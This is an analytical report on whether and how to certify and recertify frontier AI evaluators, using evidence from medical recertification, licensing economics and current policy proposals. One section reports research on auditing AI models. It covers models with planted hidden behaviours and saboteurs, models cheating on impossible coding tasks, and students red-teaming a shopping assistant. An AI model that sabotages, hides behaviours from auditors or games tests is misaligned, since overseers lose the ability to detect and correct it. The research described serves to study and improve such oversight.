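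The closest data on this kind of work come from *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026). Two assessors used the same evidence to score the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave identical scores for 18 controls and were within one level of each other on 29. They tended to disagree when a document described a control but nothing showed that anyone enforced it. For example, a company might say it scans new code for weaknesses but have no automatic check that blocks unscanned code.

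An exam should include such cases. Examiners could write the records of a fictional developer, include a safety rule that its staff routinely break, and hire actors for the interviews. They would need to tell candidates beforehand what counts as proof that a control exists. Otherwise, two good auditors might give different answers, as these assessors did.

This exam would have little in common with an auditing game, so it would make sense to certify the two kinds of work separately. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar, with several levels of certification and endorsements for specialties.

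### Who is being tested when AI does the probing?

AI agents already do a lot of the work that a human certificate would cover. By July 2025, Anthropic had one agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours and another that wrote tests for behaviours a researcher had specified. The second agent's tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of its runs. Anthropic was using such agents in its audits of real models. A certification scheme could test the evaluator alone, the agent alone, or the two together.

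Testing people without AI makes it clear whose skill the score reflects. But such an exam would measure a way of working that is going out of use, and it might reject people who do well with the right tools. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that, in a set of hacking challenges, purely automated attempts succeeded 76.9% of the time, attempts that mixed automated and manual work 63.1%, and purely manual attempts 47.6%. However, participants chose their own methods, and only 3–5% of them used any automation. Those who did may have been the most skilled, which would explain part of the difference in success rates.

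Help from AI can also make people less careful, though it improved results in one study. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students, most of whom had never done any red-teaming, to make a shopping assistant misbehave. Each student worked for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without it. The average success rate was 4.0% without help and 14.2% with it, although 35 students failed every time in both conditions.

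The AI system also looked for failures in the assistant's replies and drafted the students' reports. It flagged 275 of 310 exchanges as failures, while the researchers counted only 51 successful attacks. The students chose the same type of failure as the AI system in 264 of the 275 flagged exchanges. They submitted 150 of its 160 draft reports unchanged. A polished report might therefore earn a good mark even if the person who submitted it had hardly thought about it. Professionals may be more sceptical than students, but the study doesn't test that.

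Tools are easier to test than people. An examiner can run a tool thousands of times, which removes most of the luck, and the tool doesn't remember the answers unless someone saves them. But the results depend on how the tool is set up. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to measure how readily models would cheat on impossible coding tasks, with scores from 1 to 10. For one pair of auditing and target models, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditing model could also look at a real codebase. For another pair, it rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditing model could read records of the target's earlier behaviour. Most of that increase seemed to come from a short description of the benchmark that had produced those records.

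A certificate for Petri would thus be weak evidence of the quality of an audit by someone who had set it up differently. Tool makers could also prepare a special version for the exam, as the sellers of payment-card scans may have done. Testing tools is worthwhile, but someone would still have to check the person who configures them and interprets the output.

Testing the person and tool together comes closest to the real job, and the game with Anthropic's saboteurs shows why this matters. Petri's overall report, on its own, exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The individual conversations contained evidence against the other two, but it was lost when the tool averaged and summarised the results. Bowman found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their audits still need a human.

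Examiners could measure what the person adds by running the tool alone on the same cases:

person's contribution = score with the tool − score of the tool alone

In Anthropic's game, Bowman and the tool together found three saboteurs and the tool alone found one, so Bowman contributed two. This is only an illustration, because it involved one person and three saboteurs. In a real exam, the candidate could also receive tool reports in which the examiner has planted mistakes, such as a summary that leaves out clear evidence of sabotage or an alarm about a harmless conversation. A candidate who accepts everything, as many of the students did, would do badly.

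This seems the best of the three options, but the certificate would be tied to tools that keep changing. For example, an exam in October 2026 would not have covered the method that Kane and colleagues published that November. They briefly train a small part of a model to show a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form learns it faster than one that doesn't. This separated flawed models from clean ones when ten prompting methods could not, though the researchers haven't yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

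As the tools improve, evaluators' measured contribution may shrink, and some competent evaluators may add nothing on routine cases. An exam in finding hidden behaviours would then have little point. Someone would still have to decide which dangers to look for and whether the evidence is good enough to release the model, and experts are most likely to disagree about those judgements.

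## What does recertification cost, and who pays?

For American doctors, the time spent on recertification is worth about nine times as much as the fees. On rough assumptions, a similar scheme for frontier AI evaluators might cost around $5 million a year. Developers could easily pay that, but it would be harder to spare the people needed to write and take the tests.

### What doctors spend

Sandhu, Dudley and Kazi (2015), in *A Cost Analysis* of ABIM's recertification programme, estimated that it would cost an average of $23,607 per doctor from 2015 to 2024. That average covers everyone the board certifies, including specialists with several certificates, but *Medical specialty certification in the United States* (Fisher and Schloss, 2016) gives it as the cost to a general internist. The estimate was $16,725 for general internists and $40,495 for doctors who treat cancer and blood diseases.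 The estimated national total was $5.7 billion and 37.1 million hours of doctors' time.

Sandhu and colleagues valued each hour at the doctor's hourly pay plus 34% for benefits, which came to $122.74 for a general internist. They used the same rate for evenings and weekends, reasoning that a doctor who could earn that much by working but chooses to rest must value the rest at least as highly. This makes sense for doctors who set their own hours, but less sense for those on a fixed salary, who may be unable to earn more by working longer.

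The hours are the weakest part of the estimate, because nobody had measured them precisely. Sandhu and colleagues used 12.5 hours a year for learning modules, the middle of ABIM's own range, and added 1.5 hours for paperwork. They assumed a total of 42 hours for a year with an exam. One certificate would take 168 hours over ten years, before subtracting training that doctors would have done anyway. Some commentators quote 150 to 200 hours a year, which looks far too high. They may have mistaken a ten-year total for an annual one.

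Changing the assumptions makes a large difference to the total:

| Assumption | National cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | $5.7 billion |
| Modules take 20 hours a year | $8.4 billion |
| Time on recertification is worth 25% less than time with patients | $4.4 billion |
| None of doctors' existing training counts towards renewal, instead of a quarter | $6.8 billion |
| Half of it counts | $4.9 billion |

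The study left out travel and revision courses, which can add several thousand dollars per doctor over a decade. It also assumed that nobody would retire early because of the programme.

The programme would have to save $2,692 per doctor each year to pay for itself. If the saving of $167 per Medicare patient in the 2014 study of internists were real and still applied, about 16 patients per doctor would be enough. Sandhu and colleagues warn against applying that figure directly, because the 2014 study covered a different programme and different doctors.

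Fees have risen as well. Fisher and Schloss report that recertification in general internal medicine cost $795 in 2000 and $1,940 in 2014, an increase of 144% (they misstate it as 244%). ABIM's *MOC Fees* now lists $220 a year for the first certificate and $120 for each additional one, plus $700 for anyone who takes the ten-year exam. Over a decade, a general internist pays $2,200 with the quarterly questions or $2,900 with the exam. The $2,200 is 13% more than the 2014 fee, a smaller rise than general inflation.

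The quarterly questions take about four hours a year, according to Medical Economics' *Most physicians are using ABIM's longitudinal knowledge assessment to maintain board certification*. ABIM's own data in *LKA Enhancements in 2025* (2024) support this estimate, with doctors averaging slightly less than two minutes per question and getting up to 120 questions a year. The estimate covers only the time spent answering. Doctors may also read the explanations, and they still have to earn training points.

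Four hours a year is 40 hours over a decade, almost the same as the 42 hours that Sandhu and colleagues assumed for an exam year. The new format therefore saves time only if doctors used to prepare for longer than that. Many probably did, since 89% of 515 doctors in one American survey said they needed at least a month to prepare for the ten-year exam.

Singh, McCrae and colleagues (2025) give a much larger figure in a paper whose title refers to a "$12 billion" certification process. They estimate $9.1 billion for continuing certification alone. That equals an average fee of $263 a year multiplied by 988,737 certified doctors and 35 years, so it seems to cover fees over whole careers. This is about $260 million a year, not counting doctors' time.

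### Does recertification drive doctors out?

Critics often say that recertification drives doctors out of medicine. A commentary in Medical Economics' *Best of 2024* (2024) argues that doctors are leaving for good because of it, but supports this with surveys of what doctors think of the programme. In one survey of American rheumatologists, 67.4% expected it to cause early retirement, which doesn't establish how many people actually left.

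The most direct attempt to find out whether compulsory recertification leads older doctors to stop working uses state laws against it. Six states have barred licensing boards, hospitals and insurers from requiring recertification, and nine have passed narrower laws. *Anti-Maintenance of Certification and Elderly Physician Supply* (Shakya, Nepal and Timmons, 2024) compares these states with the rest between 2006 and 2020. After the laws passed, the share of working doctors who were 60 or over rose by 0.7 percentage points relative to other states, from a base of about 28%. In states with full bans, it rose by one percentage point.

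This could easily be chance. Shakya and colleagues also assigned the laws to states at random 1,000 times, and their real estimates fell within the range that 95% of these random assignments produced. The effect also appeared among the oldest doctors, which is odd. An internist who turned 60 in 2018 was 32 in 1990, so many in that age group had lifetime certificates and never had to recertify.

An earlier survey found that few general internists had left medicine. In *Who Is Maintaining Certification in Internal Medicine—and Why?*, Lipner, Bylsma and colleagues (2006) asked doctors who had certified between 1990 and 1992 whether they had renewed. Among general internists, 21% no longer worked in internal medicine. Of those, 78% had moved to another medical field and only 5%, or about 1% of all general internists, had retired or left medicine. Doctors who had not renewed mostly said that renewal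 took too much time, cost too much or wasn't necessary for their job.

Only half of the doctors replied, and those still in the field were 47 on average, so the survey provides little evidence about doctors close to retirement. English consultants left NHS hospitals faster after revalidation began, which is better evidence that a renewal requirement can bring retirement forward. Some older American doctors probably also retire a little sooner, but nobody has a reliable figure.

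### Petitions and lawsuits

The petitions against ABIM's 2014 changes achieved more than any lawsuit has so far. In February 2015 ABIM apologised, suspended several requirements and let doctors count ordinary training towards renewal. It also dropped a plan to list doctors with lifetime certificates as "not meeting" its requirements if they stayed out of the programme. It kept the higher fees but promised not to raise them again until after 2017.

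Money was a large part of the dispute. ABIM gets 98% of its revenue from doctors' testing fees, according to Fisher and Schloss, and its foundation bought a $2.3 million condominium in 2007. Across all specialties, the boards' assets exceed their debts by $839 million, according to *Today's radiologist workforce will spend nearly $984M on certification* in Radiology Business. Fisher is not a neutral source, since The Hospitalist names him among the doctors who raised more than $300,000 for a lawsuit against ABIM.

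In that lawsuit, the doctors accused ABIM of illegal tying, by using its control of initial certificates to make them buy renewals. They lost on appeal in 2021. The judge wrote that the facts suggested the doctors had been "able to resist the economic pressures" to renew, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical Board Wins Appeal of Antitrust Suit Over Credentials* (2021). A separate suit accusing the American Board of Medical Specialties of conspiring to restrain trade failed on appeal the same year, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Section 1 Complaint Against Medical Board*.

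Radiologists lost a similar tying case in 2022. The court found that renewal was not equivalent to the courses doctors buy to keep their state licences, according to Bloomberg Law's *Radiology Board Defeats Antitrust Suit About Credential Programs* (2022). Psychiatrists and neurologists came closer in October 2025, losing by two votes to one. According to MLex's *American Board of Psychiatry and Neurology wins against US tying case* (2025), the court accepted that their complaint showed a monopoly but not illegal tying. The same court refused to rehear the case in January 2026.

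One case against ABIM is still going. In July 2026 a court let osteopathic doctors and their associations pursue a monopolisation claim and dismissed their other claims, but allowed them to try those again, according to *ABIM Lawsuit* (2026) from the American College of Osteopathic Internists (ACOI), one of the plaintiffs. None of these rulings decides whether recertification is worth its cost, because the courts considered only whether the boards had broken competition law.

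The boards reply that the programme doctors rebelled against has largely gone. They note that 85% of doctors due for assessment now choose the quarterly questions over the old exam, and ABIM reports that three in four participants would recommend the questions to a colleague. Doctors clearly prefer the new format, but they had to choose one of the two to stay certified, so the 85% may include many who would rather do neither.

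### An estimate for frontier AI

The yearly cost per evaluator of a scheme with a practical test is roughly

cost = *F* / *N* + *h* × *w* × (1 + *r*) / *T*

where *F* is the yearly cost of building and running the test, *N* the number of people in the scheme, *h* the hours each test takes, *w* the value of an hour, *r* the share who have to resit and *T* the years between tests.

There is no register of frontier evaluators to count, but so few organisations do the work that 300 people, including developers' own staff, is a reasonable guess. The other assumptions are:

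| Item | Assumption | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per test | 42, including preparation | Same as an exam year for doctors |
| Value of an hour | $200 | A salary of about $310,000, plus 34% for benefits |
| Resits | 10% | Between 7% and 13% of doctors fail |
| New test cases | 50 a year, at 100 hours each | Old cases leak or go out of date |
| Computing, security, marking and appeals | $1 million a year | A guess |
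| Years between tests | 1 | Much of the knowledge dates quickly |

The new cases cost $1 million a year, which brings *F* to $2 million. Medical boards spend a similar amount on exams. Sleep Review's *Study examines fees finances medical specialty boards* reports that exams made up 21% of the boards' $239 million in expenses in 2013, an average of about $2.1 million for each of the 24 boards. Some of their staff costs would add to that.

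The evaluator's own time costs 42 × $200 × 1.1 = $9,240 a year, however many people take part. The cost of building the test depends heavily on the number of people who share it:

| People in the scheme | Test-building cost per person | Total per person | Total for the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20,000 | $29,240 | $2.9 million |
| 300 | $6,667 | $15,907 | $4.8 million |
| 1,000 | $2,000 | $11,240 | $11.2 million |
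| 10,000 | $200 | $9,440 | $94.4 million |

If 300 people split the cost of the test, each would pay about 30 times what ABIM charges an internist each year. A single test probably wouldn't be enough. If biologists, hackers, specialists in hidden behaviours and auditors of company governance each had a separate test at the same price, about 75 people would share the cost of each. The cost would rise to about $35,900 per person, or $10.8 million for the field.

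Testing evaluators every three years instead of every year would cut the total cost by only 39%, to about $9,700 per person. If a third of them were due each year, their time would cost a third as much, but examiners would still need new cases every year. Testing everyone in the same year would save more, but it would take the whole field away from its work at once.

A shortage of examiners may limit recertification more than money does. The American Board of Psychiatry and Neurology has more than 300 volunteer doctors on its exam committees, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2025). That is as many people as there are in the whole field of frontier evaluation under these assumptions. The people best qualified to write the exam cases also need to be tested, and they can't fairly sit an exam they wrote.

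### Could the field afford it?

The six companies that signed the White House Accord could split $4.8 million, paying about $800,000 each. Even for a company at Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold, that would be 0.16% of revenue.

The effect on the price of an audit would also be modest. Contracts for outside assessments are mostly confidential, so there is no public price to use. Suppose an audit takes five people eight weeks. At $200 an hour, their time costs $320,000. A team that does five such audits a year would have to add about $15,900, or 5%, to each to cover its recertification. With four separate tests, the increase would be 11%.

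Specialists who evaluate models only occasionally would face a much heavier burden. A virologist who tests models for three weeks a year does about $24,000 worth of work at the same rate. Recertification would cost about $15,900, or two-thirds of that. Subsidising their fees would help keep such specialists in the field, but the 42 hours would still equal about a third of the time the virologist spends testing models.

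Writing and taking the tests would use about 18,900 hours a year across the field. That is the working time of nine full-time evaluators, or 3% of the assumed 300. The average loss is small, but a failed test could disrupt an audit. If each member of a four-person team has a 10% chance of failing, there is a 34% chance that at least one fails. If that person has to wait a month for a resit, the team must delay its audit, find a replacement or go ahead without one of its specialists.

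Delaying a model's release could cost more than the recertification scheme itself. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue earns about $42 million a month. If a new model would raise that by 10%, a one-month delay would cost $4.2 million, nearly as much as a year of recertification for everyone. Larger developers would lose more, which would give them a strong reason to release the model before the audit was finished or to pressure examiners into passing candidates.

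Whether recertification is worth its cost depends on how many mistakes it would prevent. If missing a dangerous ability caused $1 billion of harm, a scheme costing $4.8 million a year would break even by cutting the yearly chance of such a miss by about half a percentage point. That seems like a small reduction, but there is no evidence yet that retesting evaluators would achieve it, and losing the only virologist on a team could raise the chance of a miss by more than that.

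## Would a credential show skill or only keep people out?

Requiring a credential usually raises pay in an occupation or reduces the number of people who enter it, and researchers often find no matching gain in quality. In one exception, fewer mothers died when American states began licensing midwives in the early twentieth century. But the main studies all examine requirements for entering an occupation, not for staying in it, so they provide only indirect evidence about recertification.

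### How a minimum standard can help buyers

The economic case for credentials starts with buyers who can't judge what they are buying. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) illustrates this with second-hand cars. Suppose their quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it 50% more, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers see only the price. At a price of 1, owners offer only cars with a quality below 1. Their average quality is 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. The same thing happens at any other price, so no cars sell.

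A small addition to the example shows how a minimum standard could revive the market. If nobody may sell a car with a quality below *L*, the average quality at price *p* is (*L* + *p*)/2. Buyers will pay that price if

1.5 × (*L* + *p*)/2 ≥ *p*, or *p* ≤ 3*L*

This holds up to a price of 2, when every permitted car is on sale. With plenty of buyers, the market would settle as follows:

| Lowest quality allowed | Share of all cars sold | Price |
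|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 0% | No sales |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.50 |
| 0.67 | 67% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.25 |

A minimum of 0.67 does the most good. Raising it to 1 takes a quarter of those cars off the market, but the remaining sellers get a higher price. In 1979 the economist Leland similarly concluded that minimum standards for professions can make society better off, but that a profession that sets its own will probably set them too high. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that hidden quality is a general problem but found that a minimum standard may or may not be the right response.

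Unlike car buyers, who want good cars, an AI developer may prefer a weak evaluator, who is less likely to find a reason to delay a release. A credential would then help only if a party that wants dangers found, such as a government or an insurer, requires it.

### Who asks for licensing?

Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, argues that pressure to license an occupation comes from its own members and rarely from customers they have harmed. Barbers care far more than their customers do about who may cut hair. Members also tend to run the licensing boards. Friedman quotes the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn, who found that 75% of American boards consisted entirely of licence holders. Requirements can then grow. In 1929, none of 18 states in one study required barbers to graduate from a barber college. By the time Gellhorn wrote, states typically required it, with at least 1,000 hours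 of instruction.

Friedman opposed licensing even for doctors, but took one argument for it seriously. If an incompetent doctor starts an epidemic, the harm reaches people who never chose that doctor. This argument fits frontier AI well, because a missed danger could harm people who had no say in who tested the model.

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) gives the best estimate of what licensing costs. It compares occupations that some states license and others don't, such as dental assistants, who need a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. Licensing an occupation raised wages by 15% and cut employment by 29%. Customers valued licensed work more highly, but this made up for only 80% of the increase in price. Higher wages repaid workers for only 60% of the cost of the required training. Overall, licensing reduced the value of the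 occupation to workers and customers by about 12%.

The comparison assumes that it is more or less arbitrary which states license an occupation. It also can't directly cover doctors and lawyers, because every state licenses them. Kleiner and Soltas extended their results to such occupations and estimated that licensing them does more good than harm. They also assumed that bad work harms only the customer, which fits AI evaluation poorly. Their study therefore gives good reason to expect that compulsory credentials would reduce the number of evaluators and raise their fees, but it is much weaker evidence that the public would be worse off.

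### Tests for teachers and extra study for accountants

By 1999, 41 American states required new teachers to pass a standardised test. *Does teacher testing raise teacher quality?* (Angrist and Guryan, 2007) used national surveys, each covering almost 5,000 school districts, to study the effects of introducing these tests. A basic skills test was associated with 2.4% higher pay for teachers with a bachelor's degree, or 3.4% after allowing for each state's own trend, but new teachers did not come from more selective colleges. In states that tested subject knowledge, the share of teachers in their first few years who had a degree in their subject was 2.7 percentage points higher, but the share among first-year teachers did not clearly rise. The Hispanic share of first-year teachers was about two percentage points lower in states with a test, a large difference given an average of only about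 5% in the 1990s.

This is weaker evidence against testing than it seems, because a teacher's college is a rough measure of the teacher. People who passed a widely used teaching test had scored 224 points higher on the SAT, the college entrance exam, than those who failed, but the average scores at their colleges differed by only about 50 points. Excluding the roughly 13% who failed would therefore raise the average college score of the remaining group by only six or seven points. Angrist and Guryan estimated a rise of 1.4 points for inexperienced teachers, with a margin of about seven either way, so they could easily have missed a gain of that size. They also did not measure how much pupils learned.

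*Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2022) studied a rule that raised the college credits an American accountant needs for a licence from 120 hours to 150, in effect adding a fifth year of study. States adopted the rule at different times, so Barrios could compare accountants who qualified under it with others. The rule kept out strong candidates as well as weak ones. Those who qualified under it left public accounting at similar rates to the others, and their writing was about as good. An earlier version of the study estimated that the number of first-time exam candidates fell by 15%, according to *Study finds increasing licensing requirements does not improve the quality of services*, a commentary from American Experiment, a think tank that favours looser licensing.

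The extra year of study was hardest on people with less money. *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor* (Sutherland, 2023) reports that entry fell 13% more among minority candidates than among others, and traces the gap to family income and access to financial aid. At least half of the states have since been creating routes that let experience replace some of the study, according to Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants?*.

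The accountants' rule added coursework but didn't change the exam, so its failure counts more against prerequisites than against testing. An AI certificate would avoid that problem if anyone who passed the exam could earn it, without also needing years of professional experience.

### The midwives

Between 1900 and 1940, 22 US states began requiring midwives to hold a licence. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) reports, from death records, that deaths from pregnancy and childbirth fell by 7–8% in these states relative to the others. The average rate was 648 deaths per 100,000 births, so licensing prevented about 50 of those 648 deaths. If midwives attended 40% of births, as they did before the First World War, and only their patients benefited, those patients' death rate fell by about 18%.

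The evidence that licensing caused the fall in death rates is fairly strong. The rates showed no sign of falling in the year before a law took effect. Deaths from tetanus and from sepsis unrelated to childbirth did not follow the same pattern, though they might have if the states had just become better at preventing infection.

It is harder to say which part of licensing helped. California required midwives to graduate from a recognised school and pass an exam. Mississippi judged them on character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases. Several states also banned midwives from using forceps or giving drugs. The result therefore supports licensing as a package, and the exam may account for only part of the benefit.

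Training more people can also help without a strict ban on the untrained. Nineteenth-century Swedish law required midwives to be trained, but let traditional birth attendants step in where no trained midwife was available. Lorentzon and Pettersson-Lidbom (2021) found that doubling the number of trained midwives there reduced maternal deaths by 20–40%.

Anderson and colleagues point out that American midwifery was unregulated before these laws, and that tightening rules in an already regulated occupation may have a quite different effect. Other studies fit that idea. The accountants' rule made an existing licence harder to get, with no visible gain in quality. Air Force recruits from states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than recruits from elsewhere. These studies are few, but they suggest that a first minimum standard does more good than later additions to it.

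AI evaluation has almost no entry standard, which makes it more like midwifery in 1900 than like accountancy. A first exam might therefore do real good by removing people who can't do the job at all. Repeating the exam would add to a standard that already existed, so it would be justified only if it caught people whose knowledge had gone out of date.

### Who would an AI exam keep out?

Angrist and Guryan explain how a test can drive away good people. Someone who is indifferent to risk will take it only if

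*p* × (*w* − *a*) ≥ *c*

where *p* is the chance of passing, *w* the pay for the work, *a* the pay in the person's best alternative job and *c* the cost of the test. With a 90% chance of passing and a cost of about $15,900, as in the estimate for a field of 300 evaluators, the work must pay at least $17,700 more than the alternative. An engineer who earns $310,000 as an evaluator and could earn $300,000 elsewhere would leave. People with the best alternatives are often the most able, so the test would drive out some of the strongest evaluators first. In a draft paper on teachers, Larsen (2015) likewise found that stricter licensing tests may lead some well-qualified newcomers to choose other work.

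The test could also have the opposite effect, mainly deterring less skilled people, if skilled people need little preparation. This is more likely when the renewal exam closely resembles the job, because someone who tests models every week has already done most of the preparation. If the employer pays the fee, the burden on the evaluator is smaller still.

An exam can also reject people who are good at the job. Angrist and Guryan cite their earlier finding that a common teaching test strongly favoured graduates of education schools, even though those students were academically weak. An AI exam written by assurance firms might similarly favour people who had taken those firms' courses. Several kinds of useful evaluator could do badly:

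- A self-taught red-teamer may find attacks that nobody has published but not know the official names for the old ones.
- An academic may have invented a better method than the one in the answer key.
- A chemist may be the best judge of whether a model's instructions would work, and know little about how to configure a testing tool.

Separate exams for separate specialties would help the chemist, but not someone whose skill is so new that no examiner has written questions about it.

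An exam can also lead people to choose worse training. Angrist and Guryan suggest that would-be teachers might choose weaker colleges that focus on certification over ones that teach a subject rigorously. AI evaluators might likewise choose a course that drills them on published test cases over one that teaches them to investigate an unfamiliar model.

### Competing for candidates

In *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) predict that more organisations will start certifying AI auditors and compete by making their training and credentials cheaper and quicker. Part of this has happened, since ISACA launched its certificate the following year. But nobody has shown that standards have fallen, and Faveri and colleagues offer no data on that.

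A rough calculation shows why an easy exam could win. Suppose a fee of $1,000 and 42 hours of an evaluator's time at $200 an hour, or $9,400 per attempt. If people keep trying until they pass, and each attempt costs the same, the expected cost is

cost per attempt / chance of passing

Candidates spend an average of $18,800 on an exam that half of them pass and about $9,900 on one that 95% pass. Even without a fee, the harder exam would cost them nearly $7,000 more. If clients treat the two certificates as equal, most candidates will choose the easier exam, and the stricter certifier must relax its exam or lose business.

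Clients don't always treat certificates as equal. Employers often ask for OffSec's security certificate even though its exam is demanding. Akerlof lists brand names among the institutions that counter doubts about quality, partly because customers can punish a brand that disappoints them. Employers of security testers mostly want people who can break into systems. But if AI developers were happy with a certificate that was easy to get, reputation would protect standards less well in AI evaluation.

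Faveri and colleagues want governments to set minimum requirements for training and credentials. That would stop the worst certifiers, provided officials can define competence. But Faveri and colleagues note that it is still unclear what an AI audit should examine and what score should count as a pass. A government could avoid the race between certifiers by giving one body a monopoly, but it would then run into Leland's problem, that a monopoly can set a high standard to protect existing members. The monopoly would also earn more from resits when more people fail.

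### When clients trust the certificate too much

A certificate can make an audit look safer than it is. Suppose that 10% of new models have a certain dangerous ability, and that an evaluator without a certificate finds it 60% of the time and one with a certificate 75% of the time. If evaluators never raise false alarms and miss the ability with probability *m*, the chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous anyway is

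0.1*m* / (0.1*m* + 0.9)

| Who gave the clean report | Chance that the model has the ability |
|---|---|
| One evaluator without a certificate | 4.3% |
| One evaluator with a certificate | 2.7% |
| Two without certificates, working separately | 1.7% |
| Two with certificates, working separately | 0.7% |

The certificate is worth having, but a developer that dropped its second team because the first was certified would be less protected than before. The figures are invented, and they overstate how well two teams do together, because teams that use the same methods tend to miss the same things. How much clients would relax their other precautions is also unknown.

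Even an excellent evaluator can produce a bad audit if the developer allows only three days' access, withholds the version without safeguards, or hands over only selected records. A certificate shows only a person's ability on exam day, so it can't reveal these limits. Approved vendors also ran the payment-card scans that let serious faults through.

### Do the proposed safeguards work?

Voluntary certification best answers the complaint that credentials keep people out, because it gives clients information without stopping uncertified people from working. Friedman argues that certified people can't exploit their position much, because clients would hire cheaper, uncertified people instead. Leland also accepted that certification would probably be better than licensing, according to a summary by the blog Healthcare Economist.

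Evaluators and auditors may ignore a voluntary certificate, as most American internists ignored recertification when it was voluntary. The certificate also may not stay voluntary. Friedman observes that many states began by certifying accountants and then reserved more and more work for those with the certificate. A handful of developers buy most evaluations of frontier AI, so a certificate they all asked for would soon work like a licence.

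Some economists doubt that even information about quality helps customers. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) describes research, co-written by its economist Jonathan Berk, in which telling consumers about practitioners' quality left those consumers worse off, because driving out charlatans reduced competition and raised prices. This is a reasonable warning about financial advisers, but it matters less for AI evaluation, because the people harmed by a missed danger would not be the ones who got the lower price.

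Limited roles for people without certificates would let a virologist or a self-taught hacker contribute to an audit while a certified lead takes responsibility for it. This suits rare specialists, and Sweden's midwifery law worked similarly. It does less for newcomers with unusual ideas, because the lead decides whom to invite and whether to believe them. Limits on what people in these roles may do can also be pointless. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which requiring doctors to supervise nurse-midwives did not change babies' birth weight or injuries but led to more caesareans. Independent researchers would still need to be free to test public models and publish their findings.

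Publishing pass rates would expose a certifier that passes nearly everyone, but a high rate is hard to interpret, as with the American test for smear readers. Publishing first-attempt results separately for academics, self-taught testers and staff of large firms would be more useful, since a wide gap might reveal an exam that rewards background instead of skill. In a small field, however, this could identify individuals. If 75 people took a specialist exam and 10% failed, most of their colleagues could name the seven or eight people from the published table.

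Separating the examiner from the seller of training removes the most obvious conflict of interest. A company that sells both, as PECB and OffSec do, has a reason to pass its own students and to write questions that its course covers. Separation would not stop independent companies from teaching to the test, and an examiner funded by fees would still gain from an easy exam if it had competitors, or from resits if it had none. A fixed budget would remove both incentives, but the examiner would then depend on whoever paid it, and in this field that could easily be the developers.

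## If a scheme were adopted, who would be tested, how often and by whom?

Current proposals mostly concern who may audit frontier AI and who can revoke that permission. A workable recertification scheme would probably test the people who lead evaluations, including developers' own staff. It would also repeat some finished audits, because a skills test can't detect whether an auditor had a conflict of interest or too little access to the system. A trial with about 60 evaluators could detect only a large effect from retesting.

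### The current proposals

Brundage and colleagues want the field to set up an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors. Candidates would first qualify in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then earn endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its makers intended). A firm could earn accreditation based on its credentialed staff and its quality management, and governments could require accreditation before buying a firm's services. People without a credential could still do limited audit work, such as technical analysis, so newcomers could learn on the job.

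They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects American financial audits. A non-profit body would write standards for a government to approve and could fine auditors or revoke their credentials. It could check an audit by asking a second auditor to repeat the work with the same access.

Their recommendations set no interval for qualifying again, although they expect accreditation standards to rise over time. They say an audit's assumptions can stop holding within days or weeks, and that its findings should then lapse automatically. Under their recommendations, though, the credential of the person who signed the report could stay valid indefinitely unless someone revoked it. Staff of METR and Apollo Research, which would be among the obvious first applicants, helped write the paper.

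The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) focuses on who chooses the auditor. Developers now choose their own, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the next contract. The memo proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits, using fees from developers that opt in. It argues that government should oversee private auditors rather than rely on agencies to do the audits, because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence and expertise.

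A clearinghouse would need to know which evaluators can handle which dangers, so it could use the test results. It could also refuse to assign work to anyone whose certificate had lapsed, which would give certification more force than it has in the many American hospitals that let doctors keep practising without it. The weakness is that the fee is opt-in, so developers that dislike scrutiny could stay out.

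The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, deals more directly with outdated knowledge. Its July 2026 text, since revised, would have the Commerce Department license auditing organisations. Applicants would list their staff's technical qualifications and explain how their methods will keep pace with new models. The licence would have no fixed term, but the department would have to revoke it if new technology made the holder's methods obsolete. Officials could also order a new assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings.

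Revoking obsolete methods is better targeted than a fixed renewal date, because a method may fail within six months or stay sound for five years. But it works only if the department notices when a method has become obsolete. The bill would also protect licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. A merely careless auditor would have little to fear apart from losing the licence, so the department's checks would have to be thorough.

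Britain is starting with individuals. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium, led by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, for an initial year. In that time it is to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and list the information that AI assurance providers need from clients. A certification scheme would come later, probably beginning with AI auditing, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). TechUK, a trade association, leads the consortium's industry advisory group.

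DSIT, the government department behind the consortium, also considered accrediting firms or certifying methods, but decided the market was not mature enough. Firms offer such varied services that a common standard would be hard to write. Certifying a method might imply agreement among experts that doesn't exist, and slow the method's improvement. Both reasons also apply to examining people. DSIT partly accepts this, since it wants the skills framework finished before anyone designs a certificate.

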